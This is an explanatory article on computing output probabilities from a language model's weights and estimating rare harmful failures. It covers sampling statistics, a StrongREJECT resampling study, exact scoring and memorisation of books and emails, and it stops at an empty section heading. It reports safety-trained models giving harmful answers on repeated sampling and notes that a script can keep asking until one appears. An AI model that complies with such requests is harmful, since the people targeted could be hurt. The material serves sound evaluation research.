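# Computing output probabilities and estimating rare failures from a language model's weights

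## How language models choose words by chance, and what repeated sampling can measure

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It picks each piece partly at random, so the same question can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Investigators who find a harmful answer want to know how likely it was and how often similar answers occur. They can run the model many times and count the failures. If they have the model's internal numbers, they can also calculate probabilities directly.

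### From scores to words

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Given those words, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token. In the illustration, these are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If it picks "all", the probability that the next token is "the" is 0.77.

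A model's context is everything it has received before it writes. In a chatbot, this usually includes more than the user's text. Jurafsky and Martin describe the system prompt, a set of instructions silently placed before that text. For example, an instruction to be helpful, knowledgeable and concise may precede a question about the capital of France. The same words typed into two products can therefore lead to different probabilities for the answer.

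A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn a context into probabilities. The developer sets them by training the model on very large amounts of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run, inspect and change the model. Others keep the weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), a service that accepts a context from a customer's program and sends back text.

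The last step of the model's calculation gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A formula known as softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on the statistical character of language models, gives it in this form:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $K$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with three words that might follow "The dog chased": "cat" with a logit of 2.0, "ball" with 1.0 and "car" with 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. At a temperature of 0.5, "cat" rises to 0.86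 (the paper mistakenly prints 0.90) and "car" drops to 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are closer together, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19.

Temperature strongly affects how often rare failures occur. Halving it made "car" about five times less likely, and an answer that needs several unlikely tokens has its probability reduced in a similar way at each one. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding and in principle gives the same answer every time. A failure rate therefore depends on the model, the context and the sampling settings, and is hard to interpret if the settings aren't reported.

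Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text, as *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these systems, sets out formally. In the textbook example the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. An exponential is never zero, so softmax leaves every token with some chance at every step. It follows that a model defines a probability for every possible text, harmful ones included, whether or not anyone ever sees the model write it. (An operator can break this by adding a rule that cuts off unlikely tokens.)

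### Three questions about one failure

An investigator with a harmful output in hand can ask:

1. How probable was this exact text in this context?
2. How often does this context produce a failure of this kind?
3. How often do users' inputs, taken together, lead to one?

People easily confuse the probability of an exact answer with the probability of any answer of that kind, and the two can be very different. Suppose a chatbot has given someone instructions for poisoning a neighbour's dog, in an answer 200 tokens long. If each token had a probability of one half, the exact text had a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. A polite refusal of the same length, with tokens just as likely, would have the same probability. Any particular long text is improbable because there are so many possible long texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. The same context might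 still produce some set of poisoning instructions once in every fifty runs.

The failure rate in one context adds up the probabilities of all the texts that count as failures. Deciding what counts is the job of a judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. If $h(x; c)$ equals 1 when the judge marks output $x$ as a failure in context $c$, and 0 otherwise, the rate is

$$Q(c) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\, h(x; c)$$

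The probability of the exact harmful text is a single term in this sum. It is a lower bound on the failure rate, usually a very low one, and doesn't show how much the other terms add.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. This is the failure rate in one context. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), Jones, Tong and colleagues found that measuring this rate by sampling took too much compute, so they used the probability of one fixed, hand-written text as a proxy. The proxy takes little compute, but it leaves out every other wording of the same failure.

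The rate across inputs averages $Q(c)$ over the contexts that users produce, so it depends on the users as well as on the model. A context in which the model fails once in fifty runs adds almost nothing to this average if hardly anyone produces it.

An investigator also cannot assume that similar questions have similar rates. Angell and colleagues used xAI's Grok-3 model to reword harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a subset of 100 requests, they then drew 100 answers per wording from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The original wording produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of the requests, while the wording they had estimated to be riskiest did so for 61%.

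### The arithmetic of counting failures

The obvious way to measure the failure rate in one context is repeated sampling, which means running the model $n$ times, having the judge check each output, and dividing the number of failures by $n$. This method needs no access to the weights, so it works through an API.

The trouble is the number of runs. If the true rate is $p$, the relative standard error of the estimate (the typical size of the error, as a share of the true value) is

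$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

For small $p$ this is very nearly $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of failures, so the precision depends on how many failures turn up. A hundred failures give an error of about 10%, and collecting them takes about $100/p$ runs, or ten million runs for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If each answer is 300 tokens long, the model has to write three billion tokens for a single context, and the judge has to assess every answer.

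| True failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing any failure | Runs for a 50% relative error | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4 million | 100 million |

Often none of the sampled outputs is a failure, so the estimated failure rate is zero even though the true rate may be higher. A context with failure rate $p$ produces $n$ clean outputs in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds roughly $3/n$, so $3/n$ serves as a 95% upper limit on the rate. After 300 clean outputs the rate could still be 1 in 100, and after 10,000 it could still be 3 in 10,000. This approximation fails for very small $n$. After one clean output, the rate could still be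 95%, since a context that fails that often gives a clean output one time in twenty. Angell and colleagues observe that safety evaluations often draw just one output per context and that some more thorough ones draw hundreds, but even hundreds of clean outputs cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

With a handful of failures the investigator can at least put limits on both sides. The standard tool is the exact interval of Clopper and Pearson. Its lower end is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have only a 2.5% chance. Its upper end is the rate at which a count as low, or lower, would have only a 2.5% chance. Ten failures in 10,000 runs give an estimate of 0.001 and an interval from about 0.00048 to 0.0018, so the top is nearly four times the bottom. (Angell and colleagues use the same example, but a misprint puts their upper limit at 0.00018, below the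 estimate itself.)

All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that the rate stays the same. Someone who samples through an API has to trust the provider not to change the model or its system prompt during sampling.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues tested how often models that look safe on one try have a low but real failure rate. They gave five safety-trained open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, such as how to write a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. They used no jailbreaks, which are special wordings designed to defeat a model's safety training. They first took one greedy answer per request, then 10,000 random answers at a temperature of 1.0. A small model trained by StrongREJECT's creators scored the answers from 0 to 1, and any score of 0.75 or more counted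 as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judged by the single greedy answer, four of the five models look almost perfectly safe, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe. Larger samples show differences between them and can also reverse a ranking. When the team drew few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave harmful answers to more.

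The right-hand column shows the share of requests that failed at least once in 10,000 answers, so a request that fails half the time counts the same as one that failed once. A request with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has only a 10% chance. Many of the requests on which Olmo-3-7B never failed may therefore have failure rates that the test was too small to detect. False alarms by the judge would instead inflate the column, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself mark 63% of requests as failing. The two columns also differ in temperature, so the larger number of answers may not explain the whole gap between them. The models are small, and the exact percentages should not be applied to the much larger systems behind commercial chatbots. Even with these limits, the results seem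 to show that one harmless answer is very weak evidence that a context is safe.

Low failure rates matter because people use language models so much. In July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 2.6 billion a day. The audience has since grown. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosures, gives 1.2 billion weekly users for September and October 2026. At 2.6 billion messages a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about 2,600 failures a day. A pre-release test with a few thousand messages would almost certainly find none. Jones and colleagues set out to close this gap between testing and deployment. Even a service with a million queries a day would average one failure daily, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

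Those figures use the rate across inputs. A one-in-a-million rate on a single harmful request is less alarming, because few of the day's messages are requests of that kind. But a person who wants the harmful answer can keep asking. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a short script that asks 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting the answer at least once.

Repeated sampling can estimate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 reasonably well. If the rate is one in a million, getting within about 10% takes 100 million runs per context. Most of that computation is wasted, because the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, but counting failures uses only the finished text. Someone with the weights can keep those probabilities and use them to calculate how likely an exact text is without sampling. They can also use them for importance sampling, which draws samples from a more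 failure-prone model and corrects for the difference.

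## Computing the probability of one exact output

Anyone with a model's weights and the text of a harmful reply can calculate how probable that reply was without generating anything. This method, called exact scoring, involves running the finished text through the model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The result is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because any long text has a tiny probability and the same harm can be worded in many ways.

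### One pass through the model

A model writes one token at a time, but an investigator already has the whole reply, so the model can process the context and the reply together in one forward pass, a single run of the calculation from input to logits. The pass gives a set of logits at every position in the text. The steps are:

1. Join the context and the reply, and split them into tokens just as the deployed system did.
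2. Run the model once over the whole sequence.
3. At the position before each reply token, turn the logits into probabilities with softmax and look up the token that actually follows.
4. Take the logarithm of each of these probabilities and add them up.

In symbols,

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

where $c$ is the context, $x_t$ is token number $t$ of the reply, $x_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before it, and $T$ is the reply's length. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the program always supplies the actual next token, whatever the model would have picked. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, fed the text in one token at a time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, pointed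 out that a single pass gives all the logits, and takes less time than generating the text once.

Programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities because the product of the probabilities can be too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The 200-token reply in the earlier example has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so a program that multiplied the probabilities would return zero. The sum of their natural logarithms is about −139, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

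Suppose a chatbot normally refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog, but one reply began "Sure, here is how". The model gave the five tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.02 | −3.912 | 78% |
| , | 0.9 | −0.105 | 2% |
| here | 0.5 | −0.693 | 14% |
| is | 0.8 | −0.223 | 4% |
| how | 0.95 | −0.051 | 1% |
| All five | 0.00684 | −4.985 | |

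The opening had a probability of 0.00684, or about 1 in 146. The first token, "Sure", accounts for nearly four fifths of the opening's negative log probability. After "Sure", the other four tokens followed about one time in three. This suggests that the reply turned harmful at its first word, so an investigator would start there.

A token can have a low probability without being the turning point, as a rare surname often does, and a reply can drift into harm through a series of likely tokens. The investigator can check the probabilities of the alternatives at the same position, which the forward pass also provides. If most of the remaining 98% went to words that open a refusal, then "Sure" was where the model departed from its usual behaviour. If it went to "Certainly" and "Of course", then "Sure" was just one of several likely ways to start complying.

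Strictly, 0.00684 is the probability that a reply begins with these five tokens. To get the probability of a complete reply, the investigator has to multiply by the probability of the special token that ends it. The investigator must also use the deployed system's sampling settings, since some settings rule out unlikely tokens.

### Why a long text always looks improbable

If every token in a 50-token text has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 0.5%. At 100 tokens, the probability falls to 0.0027%, even though neither text contains a surprising word. An expert who told a court that a harmful reply had a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ would therefore give it almost no information about whether the reply was unusual.

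One remedy is to average over the tokens. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is the single value that, repeated at every token, would give the same product. Cooper and colleagues note that a 50-token text with a probability of 0.1% has a geometric mean of about 87.1%. Averaging removes most of the effect of length, but it can also hide an unlikely token that determines whether the model complies. The first token of the dog-poisoning reply has a probability of only 0.02. If the reply continued for another 195 tokens with probabilities of 0.9, its geometric mean would be about 0.88, compared with about 0.90 if the first token's probability were also 0.9.

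A better comparison uses other replies to the same context, because baselines differ a great deal between contexts. The investigator generates several hundred replies, scores each, and sees where the harmful reply's score falls among the other scores. Hayes and colleagues took the openings of five emails, generated 1,000 continuations of each, and calculated each continuation's perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The spread of perplexities varied from one email to the next, and a bell curve fitted all five distributions poorly.

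One can also ask how often a model produces texts as improbable as a given one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies this question with TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. The paper treats the log-probability of a completion as a quantity with its own distribution and estimates how often it takes extreme values. This rate doesn't automatically shrink as texts get longer.

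Even this comparison doesn't give the failure rate. A harmful reply may look ordinary because, after one unlikely token, the rest was easy to predict. Harmful replies as a group could still be very rare.

### One string, several token sequences

So far we have treated the reply as a sequence of tokens, but a reader sees only text, and different token sequences can produce the same text. For example, a vocabulary might contain "unsafe" as one token and also "un" and "safe" as two. The model gives each version its own probability.

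The probability of the string is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to split it into tokens. The standard split is the one chosen by the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose it has a probability of 0.0100, and the two other possible splits have probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001. The string then has a probability of 0.0104. Scoring only the standard split underestimates this, though usually not by much, because models train almost entirely on standard splits. The gap may be larger for misspelled words, computer code and invented names.

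Adding up the probabilities of every split is rarely possible. A string of $n$ characters has up to $2^{n-1}$ splits, which is 512 for a ten-letter word and far too many to add up for a paragraph. If the operator's logs record the tokens, the investigator can score the exact sequence the model produced. An investigator who has only a screenshot can score the standard split, but should report the result as a lower bound on the probability of the string.

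The probability that a reply starts with the letters "Sure" is the sum of the probabilities of the token "Sure", the token "Surely" if the vocabulary has it, the pair "Su" and "re", and every other token sequence that starts with those four letters and ends at the token that completes them. Summing this way turns a model over tokens into a model over characters. In practice, a program can drop sequences whose probability is negligible, and the error is at most the total probability of those it drops.

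The problem also arises at the boundary between the context and the output. A chatbot's format marks where the reply starts, but a passage from a book can be cut anywhere, even in the middle of a word. Cooper and colleagues didn't know how developers had divided books during training, so they tried a new starting point every ten characters. They also recorded results by character position, because 50 tokens may cover different stretches of text in different models.

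### Scoring the same text in two contexts

Exact scoring is at its most useful when an investigator wants to know what in the context made a reply likely. The method is to score the reply in the original context $c$, remove one element to get a new context $c'$, and score the same reply again. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')} = \exp\big(\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x \mid c')\big)$$

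This takes two forward passes and no sampling. The text is the same both times, so the effect of its length largely cancels.

Suppose the system prompt in the dog-poisoning case contained a line about helping pest-control professionals. In a second pass without the line, the probability of "Sure" drops from 0.02 to 0.0004, and the other four tokens keep their probabilities. The full opening then has a probability of 0.000137, so the line made the opening 50 times more likely, entirely by raising the probability of the first token.

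The probability of an exact output can depend strongly on how much context the model gets. In their book study, Cooper and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50 tokens word for word. Passages with a probability of at least 0.1% covered about 12.5% of the novel when the prompt was 50 tokens long, and nearly 80% when it was 800.

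A ratio of 50 applies to only one text, though, and the failure rate may change by a different factor. The pest-control line might make "Sure" more likely and "Certainly" less likely, but leave the total rate of harmful answers about the same. Removing elements one at a time can also mislead. If two lines in a system prompt are each enough to produce the reply, deleting either will change little, and the investigator must delete both to see their effect. Trying a neutral replacement as well as a deletion helps, since a gap in the instructions may itself affect the model.

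A context can also make a text likely simply by containing it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a chat version of the open model OLMo 2 32B passages to repeat, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model reproduced both sets at equal rates. If a user pasted the harmful text into the conversation, a huge likelihood ratio for that message mostly shows that the model can copy.

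### Adding up known failures

Since the failure rate in one context is a sum over all the failing texts, an investigator who knows some of them can score each one and add the results:

$$Q(c) \ge \sum_{x \in K} p(x \mid c)$$

Here $K$ is any set of distinct complete replies that the judge has marked as failures. The sum is a lower bound with no sampling error, provided that no reply is counted twice.

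The bound can be very weak, because most of the probability may lie in wordings that nobody has listed. For example, in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 1 13B with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and compared three continuations. The exact original had a probability of 0.1431. A slightly different version, which greedy decoding would choose, had 0.1477, and another near copy had 0.0671. These sum to 0.3579, so the exact text accounts for well under half of the risk of near-verbatim extraction.

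Listing all the near copies isn't feasible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Almost all of them are nonsense with a negligible probability, however, so a program only needs to find the likely ones. The paper does this with a modified beam search, a method that extends several partial texts at once and keeps the best:

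1. Start from the prompt and keep up to 20 partial continuations.
2. Extend each of them by each of its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates.
3. Keep the 20 candidates with the highest total probability, and repeat.
4. At the last token, keep all the candidates and add up the exact probabilities of those that are close enough to the original.

Every text in the final sum is a near copy with a known probability, so the sum is a lower bound on the probability of generating a near copy. For one *Gatsby* passage and Llama 2 7B, the search gave a lower bound of about 0.01 on the probability of a continuation within five edits of the original. That was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 ordinary samples. The search took about as much compute as generating 20 samples, and a set of 20 samples contained no near copies.

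The team counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, including near matches raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. In some cases the exact text had a probability of zero while its near copies had a total probability above 0.85, so scoring only the exact text would have classed those passages as not extractable.

This search works because a model that has memorised a passage puts most of its probability on a few versions of it. Harmful advice is much harder to search for, because two sets of poisoning instructions can share almost no words, and the number of edits between them doesn't indicate whether they do the same damage. A thousand known 200-token replies with probabilities around 10⁻⁶⁰ add up to about 10⁻⁵⁷, which is useless as a lower bound on a rate that might be 1 in 50.

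It helps to score only the opening of the reply. Replies that begin "Sure, here is how" have a combined probability of 0.00684. If the investigator starts the model from that opening 100 times and gets working instructions in 60 of them, replies with this opening contribute about 0.004 to the failure rate. This estimate includes some sampling error, so it is no longer a strict bound, but it is far more informative than 10⁻⁵⁷.

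### Bounds on a whole class of outputs

An investigator can compute the exact total probability of some classes of output. If the system allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer, one forward pass gives both probabilities. To find the probability that the reply's first token belongs to a given list, the investigator adds the probabilities of the tokens on the list. If the sampling rule keeps only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, there are 1,600 possible two-token openings, and 41 forward passes are enough to score all of them.

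The number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. Ten tokens under the same rule give about 10¹⁶ sequences. In a simpler model, where the next token depends only on the previous one, a program could keep the calculation small by merging all the sequences that end in the same token. A large language model's probabilities depend on all the preceding tokens, so the program has to track each sequence separately.

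A program can still give upper and lower limits on a probability without visiting every sequence. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, does this for the probability $P$ that an output satisfies a given rule. The limits start at 0 and 1. The sampling version of the procedure repeatedly draws an output, calculates its exact probability and checks it against the rule. If the output has not been drawn before, the program adds its probability to the lower limit if it satisfies the rule and subtracts its probability from the upper limit otherwise.

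*BEAVER*'s main method starts from the empty output, which has probability 1, and repeatedly expands the most probable partial output into its possible continuations. The paper proves that the method's upper and lower limits are sound at every step, that the search ends for any chosen gap between them, and that expanding the most probable partial output first is optimal. An investigator who runs out of computing time can still report valid limits, though they will be wider.

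How narrow the bounds get depends on the rule. If the rule is that a reply must not start with "Sure", the first token determines whether a reply breaks it, so the bounds meet after one token. The bounds also narrow well for a forbidden phrase, because a partial reply that contains the phrase has broken the rule however it continues. But if the rule is that a reply must not help anyone poison a dog, most partial replies can continue for many tokens before it is clear whether they break it. Checking 10,000 complete replies, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, narrows the gap between the bounds by only 10⁻⁵⁶. Verified bounds therefore suit short answers, fixed formats and forbidden strings, while for open-ended harm they are correct but usually too wide to be useful.

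### Memorised text

Exact scoring has been used most fully so far on text that models have memorised from their training data. The method suits this text unusually well because the harm comes from the exact wording, as when a model leaks someone's phone number or reproduces a page of a novel. The paraphrase problem therefore mostly doesn't arise.

Researchers had usually tested for memorisation by giving the model the start of a training text, decoding greedily, and checking whether the output matched the rest. Hayes and colleagues show how this test can miss memorised text. In one example, greedy decoding matched the original for the first 36 tokens. The original's next token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged and never returned to the original text. When sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% probability of producing the whole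 50-token original.

They replaced the yes-or-no test with a count of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p_z$, the number of independent attempts $n$ needed for a chosen chance $p$ of at least one success satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

At 16.2%, a user needs about six attempts on average, and 14 attempts give at least a 90% chance of success. Hayes and colleagues call a text $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ attempts produce it with probability at least $p$. They tested the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each from the open model Pythia 6.9B, and the calculated and observed values agreed.

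They then scored 10,000 emails from the Enron archive, which was part of Pythia's training data. Each test used 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B, but 9.04% were extractable with enough attempts. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding could also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo leaked more for any given number of attempts and chance of success.

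A model might produce a text by luck given enough attempts, so the team repeated the test on 10,000 emails that the model had not seen in training, taken from the TREC 2007 Spam classification dataset. Within 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. Part of this gap may reflect how predictable each set is, because the emails come from different sources.

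Other researchers have since adopted the measure. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes it in a framework for privacy audits. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that recover the tokens of a text over a series of steps. It multiplies together each token's probability at the step that recovers it. Hayes and colleagues also suggest using the measure for harmful text. That would work for a specific string, such as a password or slur, but harmful advice can be worded in many ways, and the measure covers only one.

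### Two hundred books and a copyright dispute

Authors and publishers have filed dozens of US copyright suits over the training of language models. Plaintiffs have called the models giant copying machines, while defendants have said that models hold only statistical correlations. Cooper and colleagues set out to measure how much of individual books specific models had memorised.

The researchers tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Half of the books were a random sample. The other half included famous titles, obscure ones, and works connected with the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit against the maker of Llama. For each book, a program took a window of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt, and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the other 50. It then moved ten characters forward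 and repeated this. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. The project ran more than 3,000 experiments and used 394 days of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs).

The team counted a window as extracted if its continuation had a probability of at least 0.1%. To check that chance could not explain such values, they scored books that the models couldn't have memorised. One was a 2025 novel, published after the Llama 3.1 models' training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the highest probability among its about 62,000 passages was around 10⁻¹⁶, far below the threshold.

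The table shows how much of two books fell within continuations that met each probability threshold. All three models had trained on Books3. The suit is named after Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
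| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most models had memorised very little of most books, with some exceptions. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but the same model had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average over the whole collection would not have shown this.

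Every window started from 50 tokens of the real book, so high coverage doesn't mean that a user can get the whole book. To test that separately, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first Harry Potter book, and let it continue from its own output with beam search. It reproduced almost the entire 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program had to add the next chapter heading.

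The 0.1% threshold was a cautious choice, and the 2026 paper on matched comparisons replaces it with a calibrated one. Cooper and colleagues score the suspected text along with $N$ control texts of the same kind and length that the model has never seen. They then calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

If none of 999 controls scores as high as the suspected text, $\hat{p}$ is 0.001. A researcher who claims memorisation only at or below that value will wrongly claim that the model memorised an unseen text in at most one of every thousand such tests, on average. This error rate depends on how well the controls match the suspected text, and the model may still have memorised a text that fails the test.

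Controls matter most for short texts. With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B correctly continued 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data for ten tokens, but also 1.84% of passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent leaks could therefore just reflect predictable text. For 50-token passages from books, the calibrated thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. In the earlier study, a passage from an unseen novel had a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ with longer prompts, so a threshold for one book and prompt length can't be assumed to work for another.

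Lawyers may want to ask whether a model has memorised a passage and whether it would produce that passage in practice. These thresholds separate the two questions. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ can be good evidence of memorisation, although nobody would ever see the model write the passage. The 2026 paper therefore uses "extractable memorization" only for text that passes the calibrated test and is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

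The first question bears on whether the model itself is a copy of the book. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, because it contains so much of the text. If a court agreed, statutory damages could reach $150,000 per work, and the court could order the destruction of copies of the model. No probability can settle that legal question, and the authors acknowledge that courts have so far been unreceptive to the derivative-work argument. They count two US decisions to date, both of which held that training can be fair use, with significant limitations. One of them was *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Meta won. (Mark Lemley, one of the authors, has represented AI companies in copyright cases.)

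The second question matters for deciding who is responsible when a user obtains a copy. At a probability of 0.1%, one person would need about 1,000 attempts on average, and Cooper and colleagues think that someone who tries that many times should bear part of the blame. But if a million people each used the same prompt once, about 1,000 would receive the passage without trying to extract anything.

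The results also weaken the case for class actions, whose members must share common legal and factual issues. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim* but most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another author named in the litigation. Showing that the model copied one of these books therefore wouldn't show that it copied the other.

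## Why the computed probability can differ from the deployed system's

Exact scoring gives the probability of a text for a particular set of weights, program, settings and context. The system that produced a harmful reply may differ from that calculation. Its operator chooses the sampling settings and runs the model on hardware that rounds numbers. The model may reason out of the user's sight before it answers, and filters, search tools or other models may also act on the request. Some of these differences change a reply's probability by a few per cent, while others can make a likely reply impossible.

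### Sampling settings

Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens with logits of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the second token has a probability of 0.119, and at 0.5 it has 0.018. Many systems also truncate, discarding unlikely tokens before picking one. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.85, the group contains only the first token, whose probability is 0.881, so the second token can never appear.

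| Temperature | Top-p | Probability of the second token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | off | 0.018 |
| 2 | off | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.269 |

The last row assumes that the program applies the temperature first. If it truncates first, the answer is 0 again, so an investigator needs to know the order as well as the values.

After truncation, the program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one:

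$$\tilde p(x_t) = \frac{p_T(x_t)}{\sum_{v \in S_t} p_T(v)} \quad \text{if } x_t \in S_t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $p_T$ is the probability after the temperature adjustment and $S_t$ is the set of tokens kept at position $t$. Truncation makes the kept tokens more likely and the removed tokens impossible, so ignoring it can overestimate or underestimate a reply's probability.

In the dog-poisoning example, "Sure" had a probability of 0.02. If the more probable tokens add up to at least 0.95, a product that samples with a top-p of 0.95 will never start a reply with "Sure". Even without this truncation, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 reduces the probability of "Sure" from 0.02 to about 0.004 if a single refusal token has the other 0.98.

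If users really did receive the reply but the reconstruction gives it a probability of zero, something in the reconstruction is wrong, such as the settings, the context or the model version. A positive probability doesn't show that the reconstruction is right, though.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the probabilities a program reports may not be those it used to draw the token, for example when it applies top-p. To convert a reported probability from one temperature to another, an investigator needs the logits of the other tokens at that position, which are easy to recompute from the weights.

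### Rounding and server load

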